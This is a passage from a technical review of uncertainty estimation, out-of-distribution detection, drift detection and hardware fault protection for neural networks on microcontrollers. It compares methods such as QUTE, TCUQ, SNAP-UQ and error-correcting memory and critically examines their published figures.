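QUTE is 3 to 14 KB larger than the plain network and takes 2 to 8% longer to run. On the larger board, Ghanathe and Wilton report that QUTE's latency is on average 31% lower than the early-exit ensemble's and 47% lower than the deep ensemble's. The reduction against the early-exit ensemble ranges from 9% on CIFAR-10 to 53% on keywords. They also describe QUTE's models as 58% smaller than the early-exit ensemble's and 26% smaller than the deep ensemble's, but the code sizes they list for this board give reductions of 18% and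 52% against the early-exit ensemble, and 7% and 16% against the deep ensemble.

On CIFAR-10, the two methods compared with QUTE were both too big for the smaller board. The deep ensemble was only 1.9 KB over the limit, so it would have fit with a slightly smaller network or program, but it would still have taken about twice as long to run as QUTE.

#### Detecting drops in accuracy

To detect gradual failures, such as a lens fogging up, Ghanathe and Wilton use a monitor that averages the confidence score over the last 100 predictions and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. In the test, an alarm counts as correct if accuracy over the same 100 predictions has fallen at least three standard deviations below its mean on clean data. At 70 beats a minute, a heart monitor takes about 86 seconds to make 100 predictions, so such an alarm can reveal a loose electrode but cannot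 flag a single beat.

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of accuracy drops that trigger an alarm. A perfect monitor scores 1, while one that raises alarms at random scores roughly the share of windows in which accuracy has dropped.

The table below gives AUPRC for detecting drops in accuracy, and AUROC for distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones and, as a separate task, from out-of-distribution inputs.

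| Method | Drops, digits | Drops, keywords | Errors, digits | Errors, keywords | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar, digits | Unfamiliar, keywords | Unfamiliar, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
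| Early-exit ensemble | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| QUTE | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

QUTE is best or joint best at detecting drops, but a score of 0.63 is modest. Half of the inputs in each test stream were corrupted, so random alarms could have scored up to about 0.5. Strong corruption is easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, QUTE's AUPRC rose from 0.30 at the mildest of five corruption levels to 0.78 at the strongest.

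#### Detecting single errors

The benefit for flagging individual predictions depends heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.87. On keywords, it rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, a small gain that hardly justifies a new training procedure.

The plain digit network scored only 0.07 on unfamiliar inputs, which were pictures of clothing. When a clothing picture was paired with a digit that the network had classified correctly, the network was more confident about the clothing about 93% of the time. QUTE raised the score to 0.84. G-ODIN, a specialised detector for unfamiliar inputs, beat QUTE on CIFAR-10 with a score of 0.95 but scored only 0.40 on the digits.

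#### Where QUTE does not win

QUTE's calibration on clean data is mixed. On the digits, its ECE was 0.026, worse than the plain network's 0.014, but its NLL was better, at 0.20 compared with 0.29. On TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, QUTE's ECE of 0.282 was better than the plain network's 0.416 but worse than Monte Carlo dropout's 0.061 and the early-exit ensemble's 0.032. The network for this task is too big for the boards anyway, and Ghanathe and Wilton say that QUTE needs additional layers on large networks.

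Temperature scaling nearly matches QUTE on clean digits, with an NLL of 0.203 against 0.199, and can add no overhead on the device. On corrupted digits, however, the plain network with temperature scaling reached an AUPRC of 0.47 at detecting accuracy drops, compared with QUTE's 0.63. Temperature scaling is therefore enough for a developer who only needs calibrated confidence scores on inputs like the training data.

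The number of heads also can't exceed the depth of the network. On the TinyImageNet network, NLL improved up to eight heads and was slightly worse with ten. Ghanathe and Wilton acknowledge that the permitted number of heads may be too small for some safety-critical applications.

### Single-pass methods that look beyond the output

Other methods use one pass without several output heads, but many are better suited to larger machines. DUQ, for instance, replaces the softmax stage with a special layer that gives a ResNet ten times as many parameters, according to Ghanathe and Wilton. Training a prior network requires out-of-distribution examples, but a developer rarely knows which unusual inputs the device will receive.

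Two methods from 2025 are designed for microcontrollers. TCUQ estimates uncertainty from how predictions change over time, and SNAP-UQ estimates it from how an input passes through the layers.

#### TCUQ: agreement over time

A camera takes many pictures a second, and the scene usually changes little between them. If the output jumps from "person" to "no person" and back, something is probably wrong. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, turn this idea into an uncertainty estimate. The device stores a short history of 16 pictures or 20 sound clips and compares the current input with those one, two and four steps back. It calculates four quantities:

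- the distance between the current softmax outputs and the earlier ones
- the change in the network's last internal features
- the share of earlier predictions with a different class
- a measure of low confidence, based on the highest softmax output and its lead over the second-highest

A logistic formula combines them into a number U between 0 and 1. The developer fits this formula in advance on labelled examples that include corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. The device then blends U with the confidence score:

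r = 0.7 · U + 0.3 · (1 − confidence score)

If U is 0.2 and the confidence score is 0.69, r is 0.23. A history of 16 inputs takes only 672 bytes, with 32 features and ten classes per input at one byte each.

TCUQ decides which values of r are too high using what Lamaakal and colleagues call streaming conformal calibration. Conformal methods normally use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps errors within a chosen rate. TCUQ has no labels in the field, so it keeps a running estimate of the 90th percentile of r and flags predictions whose r is above it. A controller keeps the share of flagged predictions below a limit, 15% by default. This controls how often the device raises a flag, but not how many of the unflagged predictions are wrong. If the lens stays foggy, r stays high, the percentile gradually rises, and the device starts accepting predictions that it would have flagged on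 the first day.

Agreement between predictions over time can also mislead. A single extra heartbeat among normal ones looks inconsistent, but it is what an arrhythmia monitor should detect. A system with a blinded camera may output "no person" for every frame, which is consistent even if someone is there.

TCUQ's reported results are slightly better than QUTE's. Its AUPRC for detecting drops in accuracy was 0.66 on MNIST digits and 0.63 on keywords, and its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.88 on digits, 0.92 on keywords and 0.87 on CIFAR-10. It is hard to tell how much agreement over time contributed, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 are collections of unrelated pictures, and neighbouring pictures usually belong to different classes unless someone sorts them.

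The reported speedups for TCUQ are inconsistent. In one passage, it is 43% faster than the early-exit ensemble on keywords and 29% faster on CIFAR-10, both on the larger board. In another, it is 27% faster on that board. The first two figures average 36%, so the passages cannot both be right if they describe the same measurements.

#### SNAP-UQ: predicting the next layer

The same five researchers also developed SNAP-UQ. When a familiar input passes through a network, the values in one layer largely determine what to expect in the next. A corrupted input may break this pattern even if the final softmax output is confident. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, add small predictors at two points in the network, one near the middle and one just before the end. Each predictor receives a compressed version of the previous layer's values. For each of the d values in the next layer,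 it predicts a mean μ and a typical spread σ. The device compares these with the actual values a:

surprise = [((a_1 − μ_1)/σ_1)² + … + ((a_d − μ_d)/σ_d)²] / d

If a predictor expects a value of 2 with a spread of 0.5, an actual value of 2.5 adds 1 to the sum, and a value of 4 adds 16. The device averages the surprise over the two points. A logistic formula then converts the average into an uncertainty estimate between 0 and 1, and can also take the confidence score into account. As with TCUQ, the developer fits the formula on labelled examples, including corrupted or unfamiliar ones.

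A predictor with r compressed inputs and d outputs has about 2dr + 2d parameters. Lamaakal and colleagues give ranges of 32 to 128 for r and 128 to 512 for d. At one byte per parameter, each predictor takes about 8 KB at the low end and 129 KB at the high end, excluding the compression step. Two predictors at the high end would fill the smaller board's flash, so the "few tens of KB" they mention requires smaller values of r and d.

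SNAP-UQ scored highest of the three methods. Its AUPRC for drops was 0.66 on digits and 0.65 on keywords, and its AUROC for errors was 0.90 on digits, 0.94 on keywords and 0.87 on CIFAR-10. On corrupted digits, it raised the alarm after a median of 24 inputs, compared with 42 for the plain network.

#### How solid are these comparisons?

The methods' own designers reported these results, and their comparisons with rival methods look weak. In both papers, the AUROC values for six rival methods match Ghanathe and Wilton's to the second decimal, as do the QUTE values in the SNAP-UQ paper, so the designers seem to have copied them from the earlier paper. The underlying networks apparently differ, since Lamaakal and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 99.0% on digits, while Ghanathe and Wilton's plain network had 91%. Some of the advantage could therefore come from a better network.

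In the latency table for SNAP-UQ, the keyword network on the smaller board takes 170 milliseconds alone but 113 with SNAP-UQ, even though SNAP-UQ adds computation. Lamaakal and colleagues write that all the methods used the same number format, but a note under the table lists 8-bit compilation and merged processing steps only for SNAP-UQ, and these probably explain the speedup. In the same table, the deep ensemble takes only 18% longer than the single network, which is hard to explain if the board runs at least two full networks one after the other. The code for SNAP-UQ is public, so another group could repeat the measurements under the same conditions for every method.

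### Bayesian networks and random weights

An ordinary network stores one number for each weight. A Bayesian network treats each weight as uncertain and stores a distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For each pass, the device draws a new value:

w = μ + σ · ε

Here ε is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training makes σ small for weights that the data determine well and leaves it larger for the others. After R passes, the device averages the outputs and measures how much they vary. This works like an ensemble of R networks but takes up only about as much space as two.

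Repeated passes use a lot of energy, partly because each one needs new random numbers. If all 6,000 of the heart monitor's weights were uncertain, 20 passes would require 120,000 random numbers for every beat. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm² Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a digital chip that generates a random value for every weight and writes it to memory uses about 6.2 times the usual energy in each pass. At that rate, 20 passes would use about 124 times the energy of an ordinary inference.

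#### Ferroelectric transistors

Enciso and colleagues propose generating the random numbers inside the memory that holds the weights. They use ferroelectric transistors, which keep their state without power. A short, weak voltage pulse leaves each of 16 tiny transistors in a random state. For each random number, a circuit switches on 8 of the 16 and adds their currents. There are 12,870 ways to choose the 8. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so the total has roughly the same distribution as ε.

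The device writes the random states only once, because writing new ones for each number would wear out the transistors. According to the measurements, the spread of the random numbers would halve within 30,000 writes.

The published figures come from three kinds of evidence:

- Measured: Enciso and colleagues built transistors on a test chip and measured their switching, their wear and the distribution of the random numbers. The distribution failed strict tests for a bell curve but came close to one.
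- Simulated or extrapolated: the energy of 640 attojoules per random number, 560 times less than the best earlier design they list, comes from this part of the work, as do the speed and area of the full design. An attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule.
- Tested in software: they trained a detector that finds people in drone pictures and made only its last layer Bayesian, with 20 samples per picture. The calibration error fell from 0.055 to 0.024, and accuracy stayed about the same.

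The 560-fold energy saving applies only to generating the random numbers, which takes 0.4% of the energy of a full operation in the simulated design. The converters that turn analogue currents into digital values take 99%. But at the earlier design's energy per number, generating the random numbers would use more than twice as much energy as everything else combined.

The simulated memory arrays would draw 89 milliwatts at 24 images a second, which is between the typical power draws of the two STM32 boards. The software test used the measured distribution of random numbers but left out ageing, which matters for a monitor that has to work for years. It also compared the Bayesian detector only with the plain one, although temperature scaling might have achieved part of the improvement on clean images without new hardware.

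#### Probabilistic memory

*Probabilistic Memory for Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Pei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general component, a memory that stores μ and σ for each weight and returns a fresh random value each time the processor reads that weight. It also works as ordinary memory, which suits networks with only a few Bayesian layers. The random numbers can come from electrical noise or a digital circuit, which increase the area per bit of a 32 KB memory by 6% and 21% respectively.

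All the performance figures are simulated; Pei and colleagues did not build a chip. They checked their simulator against detailed designs of individual circuits and found average errors of 3% for area and about 14% for time and energy. For Bayesian networks, the headline gains are a 562-fold increase in speed and a 295-fold reduction in energy relative to an Intel Xeon workstation processor. Relative to a graphics processor, both gains are about 3.5-fold. Neither comparison provides much information about microcontrollers.

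Their software test is more directly useful. They stored each mean in 8 bits and each standard deviation in 4, so a weight takes 12 bits, 50% more than in an ordinary 8-bit network. On CIFAR-10, this left accuracy at 88.9% and raised the ECE only from 3.1% to 3.7%. Four-bit standard deviations therefore seem precise enough, at least for this network.

### Comparing the methods

Of the methods designed for microcontrollers, QUTE has the best-documented memory use and running time. A deep ensemble is simpler, and is worth trying first if two or more copies of the network fit on the device. The measured memory and times in the table come from the larger STM32 board and are relative to the plain network.

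| Method | What the device computes | Extra memory | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | average over random selections of internal values | almost none | K | about K times, not measured on the boards |
| Deep ensemble | average of K separate networks | K − 1 sets of weights; 27 to 79 KB for a second network | K | 2 times for two networks |
| Early-exit ensemble | average of classifiers at several depths | 67 to 391 KB | 1 | 1.1 to 2.3 times |
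| QUTE | average of several heads at the end | 3 to 11 KB | 1 | 1.03 to 1.06 times |
| TCUQ | change over the last few inputs, plus confidence | under 1 KB of history with compact features, plus code | 1 | published figures conflict |
| SNAP-UQ | error in predicting a layer's values, with optional confidence | about 17 KB or more for two predictors | 1 | no like-for-like measurement |
| Bayesian network | average and variation over random weights | a standard deviation for each uncertain weight | R through the Bayesian layers | about R times for those layers, plus random numbers; new hardware only simulated |

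## Can a device tell that its input is corrupted or unfamiliar?

A device can easily detect a disconnected electrode or a frozen camera, and it can detect many inputs unlike anything in the training data. It is much worse at detecting a slightly corrupted input that leads to a wrong prediction. Checks for corrupted or unfamiliar inputs examine the input itself or the values inside the network, whereas confidence scores and ensembles measure uncertainty in the output.

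### Checks on the raw signal

The checks that need the least computation don't use a neural network. A range test flags readings outside the limits of normal use. A rate-of-change test flags impossible jumps, such as a motor housing that warms by 20 °C in a second. A stuck-sensor test flags a reading that repeats for too long. Most sensors produce a little electrical noise, so a hundred identical readings in a row often mean that the sensor or its connection has failed. The three tests need only the previous reading, a counter and a few comparisons per sample.

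The limits depend on the application. A thermometer that measures in steps of half a degree can show the same value for an hour in a room where the temperature barely changes. A flat ECG may mean an electrode has come off or the heart has stopped, so a monitor must not automatically discard it as bad data. Many ECG circuits send a tiny current through the electrodes to tell these cases apart, because resistance jumps when an electrode loses contact.

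A loose electrode that still touches the skin can pass all three tests. Signal-quality indices are based on the shape of the signal instead. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (Boulanger, 2026) lists slow drift, high-frequency noise and waveform consistency among their common components. In a normal rhythm, the tall peaks concentrate the signal's energy between 5 and 15 Hz, so the share of power in that band could serve as a simple index. If the share is normally 0.6 and muscle noise outside the band adds as much power as the whole ECG, the index drops to 0.3.

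Optical pulse sensors, which shine light into the skin, are harder to check. Oloko-Oba and colleagues explain that movement produces the same frequencies as the pulse, so a filter often can't separate them. In Boulanger's data, running produced movement at about 2.8 Hz, or 168 cycles a minute, which is also a plausible heart rate for a runner. A clean, regular wave may therefore come from the runner's steps rather than the pulse.

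Whether a signal is usable also depends on what it is used for. A noisy ECG may still show the tall peaks clearly enough to count heartbeats, but not the smaller waves that help to identify a supraventricular beat. A strict signal-quality threshold reduces false alarms but can cause the device to miss an arrhythmia that occurs during movement. It can also make the device look more accurate than it is, because excluding rejected segments from a test removes the hardest ones. Oloko-Oba and colleagues note that estimates of a wristband's performance can shift sharply under worst-case assumptions about the segments it could not analyse.

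### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution score measures how far an input departs from the training data. In *Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, a seminar from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, Bosco (2026) says such scores are attractive for edge devices because developers can add them to a finished network.

The energy score uses the raw scores z that go into the softmax:

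E = −ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_C))

Familiar inputs tend to produce at least one high raw score and therefore a low energy. Softmax discards how high the scores are because it depends only on the differences between them.

The distance to class centres uses the network's features, the values just before the last layer:

1. The developer runs the training examples through the finished network and records their features.
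2. For each class, the developer averages the features. The result is the class centre c.
3. The device calculates the features f of each new input and their distance to every centre.
4. If even the nearest centre is farther away than a threshold, the device flags the input.

With m features, the distance is:

d = √((f_1 − c_1)² + … + (f_m − c_m)²)

The earlier heartbeat, with raw scores 3, 2, 0, −1 and −2, has an energy of −3.37. Suppose a paced beat, which the training data did not contain, gives 0, −1, −3, −4 and −5. Each score is lower by 3, so softmax still gives 0.69 for "normal", but the energy rises to −0.37. A threshold of −2 would flag the paced beat and accept the earlier one. Distance could also separate them. If the network had only two features, the nearest centre for both beats might be "normal", at (2, 1). An earlier beat with features (2.3, 1.4) would be 0.5 from that centre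 and a paced beat with features (5, 5) would be 5 from it, so a threshold of 1.5 would flag only the paced beat.

Both scores fail in some cases. Bosco warns that different sets of raw scores can have similar energies. Five equal raw scores of 1.76 also give an energy of −3.37, even though softmax then assigns only 0.2 to each class, so it makes sense to check the confidence score as well. Distances work poorly if a class forms two separate clusters, because the centre then lies between them, where there may be no training examples.

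Developers normally set the threshold using familiar validation data. If they set it so that 95% of familiar heartbeats pass, a wearer whose heart beats 70 times a minute gets about 5,000 false flags a day.

#### What the scores cost

The energy score takes almost no extra computation, because softmax already calculates the sum of exponentials and only a logarithm has to be added. Storing the centres for five classes and 32 features takes 160 bytes at one byte per value. Yamada and Matsutani (2022), in *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning*, timed a similar calculation on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a microcontroller board with 264 kB of RAM. Updating the distances between centres took 10.6 milliseconds per input and the prediction took 148.9, so the update added about 7%. They used raw inputs instead of a network's features.

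More refined distances need more memory and computation. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. For 64 features, this requires a table of 4,096 numbers, or 16 KB at four bytes each. The full published detector also combines several layers and adjusts the input before scoring it. *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that the full detector needs four times the computation of one inference.

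Outside-the-Box, a detector that needs far fewer resources, stores the lowest and highest value of each feature for each class and flags inputs that fall outside these limits. With ten classes and 64 features, the limits take about 1.3 KB. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested a simple version in 54 combinations of networks and altered or unfamiliar data. On average, it caught 75% of the network's errors, and 68% of the predictions it flagged were wrong. Leaving misclassified training examples out when setting the limits raised the share of errors caught to 77% without adding work on the device.

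Bosco reports two tests of STMicroelectronics' own feature-based detector with 8-bit networks, one on sounds and one on pictures. The detector's balanced accuracy was 82% in one test and 94% in the other, compared with 67% and 85% for the confidence score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of familiar inputs accepted and the share of unfamiliar inputs rejected. The improvement is large, but Bosco doesn't explain the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. All these detectors also run on the same chip as the network, so a hardware fault can corrupt their scores too.

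### Why corrupted inputs get through

Researchers call it a semantic shift when new classes appear and a covariate shift when familiar classes look different. Some use "out-of-distribution" for both, which can make a detector seem more general than its tests justify.

A detector for new classes flags inputs that fit none of the known classes. A corrupted input still belongs to a known class, but the corruption may make it resemble a different one. If noise moves the features of a supraventricular beat close to the centre for "normal", the distance to that centre is short and the energy can be low, even though the prediction is wrong.

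*TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, corrupting pictures from the familiar classes made wrong predictions much harder to separate from right ones. The corrupted pictures were also hard to distinguish from pictures of unseen classes. A threshold strict enough to catch the errors would therefore reject many usable pictures.

However, detectors do sometimes respond to corruption. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) collected 31,807 pictures that closely resemble ImageNet in style but come from 637 new classes. It tested nine detectors on 13 network designs and found that recent detectors responded more strongly to familiar objects in a changed style than to new objects. Zooming in on an ostrich made two detectors score it as much less familiar, although the network still classified it correctly. Recent detectors react to many harmless changes in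 appearance, and they were no better at finding the network's errors than the highest softmax output was.

Corruption also comes in degrees, with no natural cutoff. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%. Suppose half the pictures are original and half are brightened by one step. A perfect detector, which flags every brightened picture and no original ones, would catch only 76% of the network's errors, because the rest are on original pictures, and 80% of its flags would be on correct predictions.

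In their own simulation, a perfect detector also missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, even with new classes, and it did worse with corrupted inputs. Developers should therefore test a detector on the network's actual errors, including those on corrupted inputs, because a high score for telling heartbeats from foreign signals is little evidence of safety.

Another approach is to train a check on those errors. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022), Scholz, Hauer and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to recognise inputs on which the main network does badly, before the main network runs. Their published counts for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, show that the second network rejected 37% of the pictures and the error rate on the rest fell from 12.0% to 3.3%. But it let through only 111 of the 1,000 coats, which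 the main network often confused with pullovers. A heart monitor with the same flaw might reject most of the rare beats it should detect.

Fewer out-of-distribution detectors are available for cameras that have to locate people. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most are designed for models that classify whole images, and very few for models that find objects within them.

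### Cross-checking with a second sensor

A second sensor can reveal a problem that the first one misses. If an optical sensor measures a pulse of 70 while the ECG suggests 150, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. The sensors should fail for different reasons, because two sensors on the same loose strap may go wrong together.

Boulanger combines an ECG with accelerometer measurements of movement. One part of the network analyses the ECG and another the movement. Two learned weights between 0 and 1 control how much each part contributes to the result, which is either "normal" or "arrhythmia". To test the effect of noise, Boulanger added recorded electrode disturbances to 1,000 heartbeats at each of six noise levels. At 0 dB, the noise has as much power as the ECG, and at −6 dB it has about four times as much.

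| Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy, ECG alone | Accuracy, ECG and accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 18 dB | 93.2% | 99.3% |
| 12 dB | 88.7% | 99.0% |
| 6 dB | 78.4% | 97.5% |
| 0 dB | 63.8% | 95.0% |
| −6 dB | 47.2% | 88.0% |

These gains probably overstate the benefit. The ECG recordings came without movement data, so Boulanger generated artificial accelerometer signals whose strength depended only on the amount of added noise. A real accelerometer would be a less reliable guide to the noise. The ECG-only network is also a weak comparison. About 68% of the beats in the dataset are labelled normal, so a program that labelled every beat normal would probably score higher than the network at 0 and −6 dB.

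A second test used real movement from 20 healthy volunteers. Averaged over six activities, the share of beats that the network wrongly classified as arrhythmia fell from 14.0% with the ECG alone to 4.7% with the ECG and accelerometer together. During running, it fell from 36.2% to 10.4%. This is better evidence that the accelerometer reduces false alarms. But none of the volunteers had an arrhythmia, so a network that labelled every beat during movement as normal would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show whether adding the accelerometer makes the network miss more real arrhythmias.

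The accelerometer makes the classification more robust, but it does not flag errors. At −6 dB, 12% of the results are still wrong and look like any other result. Flagging them would need a separate rule, such as marking heartbeats as doubtful when acceleration exceeds a limit. Across the six activities, false alarms rose almost in proportion to acceleration, but gesturing caused 8.2% false alarms with the ECG alone at an average of only 0.15 g. A limit low enough to cover gesturing would also flag ordinary walking, at 0.25 g.

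The network is also too large for the boards described earlier. Its ECG part has 21.8 million weights, more than ten times what the larger board's flash can hold at one byte each. Boulanger gives a processing time of 892 milliseconds per heartbeat on a faster 480 MHz microcontroller, which is longer than the 857 milliseconds between beats at 70 beats a minute. A separate movement check would need far less computation.

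### Detecting drift over many inputs

Some changes are too small to see in a single input. Suppose a vibration reading normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and wear raises its average by 0.5. Almost every reading still looks ordinary. But the average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the same shift equals five standard deviations. Drift detection uses this effect to find lasting changes in the inputs without labels. Ghanathe and Wilton apply the same principle to confidence scores in their test for drops in accuracy.

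Yamada and Matsutani built a drift detector for industrial sensors and tested it on cooling fans. An accelerometer recorded the vibration of each fan, and the software converted it into 511 values, one for each frequency from 1 to 511 Hz. The training data came from an undamaged fan in a quiet room. The device stores the centre of the training data for each class and keeps a second centre, which it updates with each new input x:

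new centre = (n · old centre + x) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of inputs already in the average. At the end of a window, the device adds up the differences between the stored and updated centres and reports drift if the total exceeds a threshold.

The table shows how many inputs the detector needed to detect each change after it began. The sudden change came from a fan with holes in a blade. The other two came from a fan with a chipped blade. In one, the chipped fan's vibration gradually replaced the normal pattern, and in the other it appeared for only 50 inputs.

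| Window | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change lasting 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs | 53 | 161 | 22 |
| 50 inputs | 60 | 157 | 62 |
| 150 inputs | 160 | 257 | missed |

With a window of 50, the detector reported the brief change 12 inputs after it ended. A shorter window allows faster detection but makes the detector more likely to report a temporary disturbance as lasting drift. *Addressing Gap between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning* (2022) describes a similar vibration monitor that runs once a second on a Raspberry Pi Pico. At that rate, the sudden damage would go unreported for 53 seconds to nearly three minutes, which is acceptable for a worn fan but far too slow for a robot arm with a person beside it.

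The method needs 69 kB of memory, compared with 619 and 1,933 kB for two methods that store a batch of inputs, but it can be slower to detect a change. On a dataset of network traffic, it needed at least 843 inputs to detect a change that the other two detected after 296.

The detector starts a window only after a single input exceeds a separate error limit, so it can miss a slow drift if that limit is too high. Once the detector finds drift, the device retrains its network on the new data. This helps when a healthy fan moves to a noisier room, but if a blade is chipped, the device would learn to treat the damage as normal.

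Healthy machines can also produce unfamiliar data. Bosco's motor monitor uses an autoencoder, like the ArrythML heart monitor, but trained on normal vibration. It analyses windows of 0.64 seconds, starting a new one every 0.16 seconds, and can average eight of them to reduce noise, which takes 1.76 seconds of signal. The training data covered seven speeds between 1,800 and 3,960 revolutions per minute, but not 2,300, so a large reproduction error at 2,300 could come from the speed instead of a fault. Autoencoders can also miss abnormal inputs, because they sometimes reproduce them well. An autoencoder for machine sounds listed in *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) takes 270 kB and has an AUROC of 0.85.

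A drift alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the predictions may still be accurate. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a test meant to detect only changes that make predictions worse. The test trains additional classifiers to agree with the original network on familiar data but disagree with it on new data. If they can disagree much more easily on the new data, the original network's predictions there are poorly supported by its training. With 100 unlabelled pictures, the test distinguished CIFAR-10 from a newer version of the dataset almost perfectly. But it trains classifiers for each check, so a small device would have to send its inputs to a larger computer.

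## How can a device detect that its hardware has corrupted a prediction?

The monitors described so far depend on the chip to calculate correctly. To detect hardware errors, a device can store check bits with the weights, repeat calculations, or test equations that hold only when the arithmetic is right. In simulations of small networks, a combination of such checks caught nearly all the errors that would have changed the output and lengthened inference by 11 to 25%. A device can't rely on low confidence to reveal these errors, because a flipped bit can make a wrong prediction look more certain.

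### Soft errors and permanent faults

A soft error leaves the hardware intact. If a radiation particle flips a bit in a stored weight, the device can repair the weight by reloading it from a good copy. A permanent fault is physical damage that typically leaves a bit stuck at 0 or 1. Suppose the memory holds the weight 5 as 00000101, and the second-lowest bit is stuck at 0. The device reads the weight correctly, because that bit should be 0 anyway. But if an update stores 7 (00000111) in the same place, the device still reads 5, and reloading the weight doesn't help.

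A device can roughly distinguish soft errors from permanent damage by repeating the inference and then reloading the weights. If the error disappears when the device repeats the inference, a soft error probably hit an intermediate result. If it disappears only after the device reloads the weights, the soft error was in memory. An error that remains after both steps suggests permanent damage.

Electromagnetic interference can also cause soft errors (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026, *MAED*). Running a chip at a lower voltage saves energy but increases bit errors (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026, *SANAI*). Designers of battery-powered devices have a strong incentive to lower the voltage.

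The available field data come mostly from larger computers. *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024) cites a rate of about 12 permanent failures per billion hours for conventional memory, from a 2014 report by Sandia National Laboratories. If that rate applied to the memory of one device, the device would average one failure about every 9,500 years, but a million such devices would have about 105 failures a year. Newer types of memory, such as resistive memory, have more permanent faults because their manufacturing is less mature and their cells wear out.

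Ahmadi and colleagues write that Google, Meta and others have reported a rising number of hardware failures in data centres. These reports show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory. But a wearable has far less memory than a server and works under different conditions, so the failure rates from data centres don't apply to it.

### Which bit changes

A flip in the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight changes the weight by 1, and the change doubles with each higher bit, reaching 128 for the sign bit. The network then multiplies the weight by an input, which multiplies the error by the same amount. If the input is 10, a flip in the lowest bit shifts the result by 10 and a flip in the sign bit shifts it by 1,280.

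A bit flip can change a 32-bit floating-point weight far more than an 8-bit weight, because some of the floating-point bits form an exponent that sets the size of the number. *ProGIP*, a master's thesis on soft errors (Joshi, 2024), gives the example of a flip in the highest exponent bit that turns 0.5 into more than 10^38. A value that large is easy to spot, unlike a damaged 8-bit weight, which always looks like an ordinary weight.

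Many bit flips do not affect the output. In *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*, Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues (2023) flipped random bits in a simulated processor while it ran three small classifiers. The output changed in 14 to 28% of the runs, but the predicted class changed in only 2 to 8%. In the other runs where the output changed, the flip altered only the softmax outputs. That is harmless if the device uses only the class, but it can push a doubtful prediction over a confidence threshold.

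An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do far more damage than random bit flips. In one published attack, flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Researchers have also used laser pulses to make a microcontroller skip instructions. Such attacks are another reason to protect devices that strangers can reach.

### Error-correcting memory

The simplest protection for stored weights is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s even. The weight 00000101 already contains two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. Any single flip makes the count odd and reveals the error, but two flips make it even again and go undetected. The parity bit also doesn't show which bit changed.

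Error-correcting memory uses several check bits, each of which covers a different selection of the data bits. The pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit, so the memory can flip it back. A standard code adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits. It corrects any single flip in the group and detects any two. This takes 12.5% more storage (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, *BARE-AI*, 2026), which is only 750 bytes for the heart monitor's 6,000 weights.

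The time spent checking can be a bigger drawback than the extra storage. Ahmed and Tahoori cite a study in which error correction slowed a program by a factor of up to 2.5. The error-correcting code also protects only data in memory. If the processor reads the right weight but multiplies it wrongly, the check bits still match and the code misses the error.

SANAI avoids the extra storage by storing the check bits inside the network. It protects the high-order bits of the most sensitive layers and writes the check bits into the low-order bits of layers that tolerate small changes. A hardware checker in the accelerator verifies the weights as they arrive from memory and increases the chip area by 0.41% in the simulated design. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal even when 12% of the bits flipped. However, the simulated errors hit only the protected layers, while real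 faults would also hit the layers that hold the check bits.

### Repeating the calculation

A device can catch arithmetic errors by doing every computation twice and comparing the results. Ahmadi and colleagues give Tesla's self-driving computers as an example. Aircraft systems often use three copies and a majority vote, so they can continue after one copy fails.

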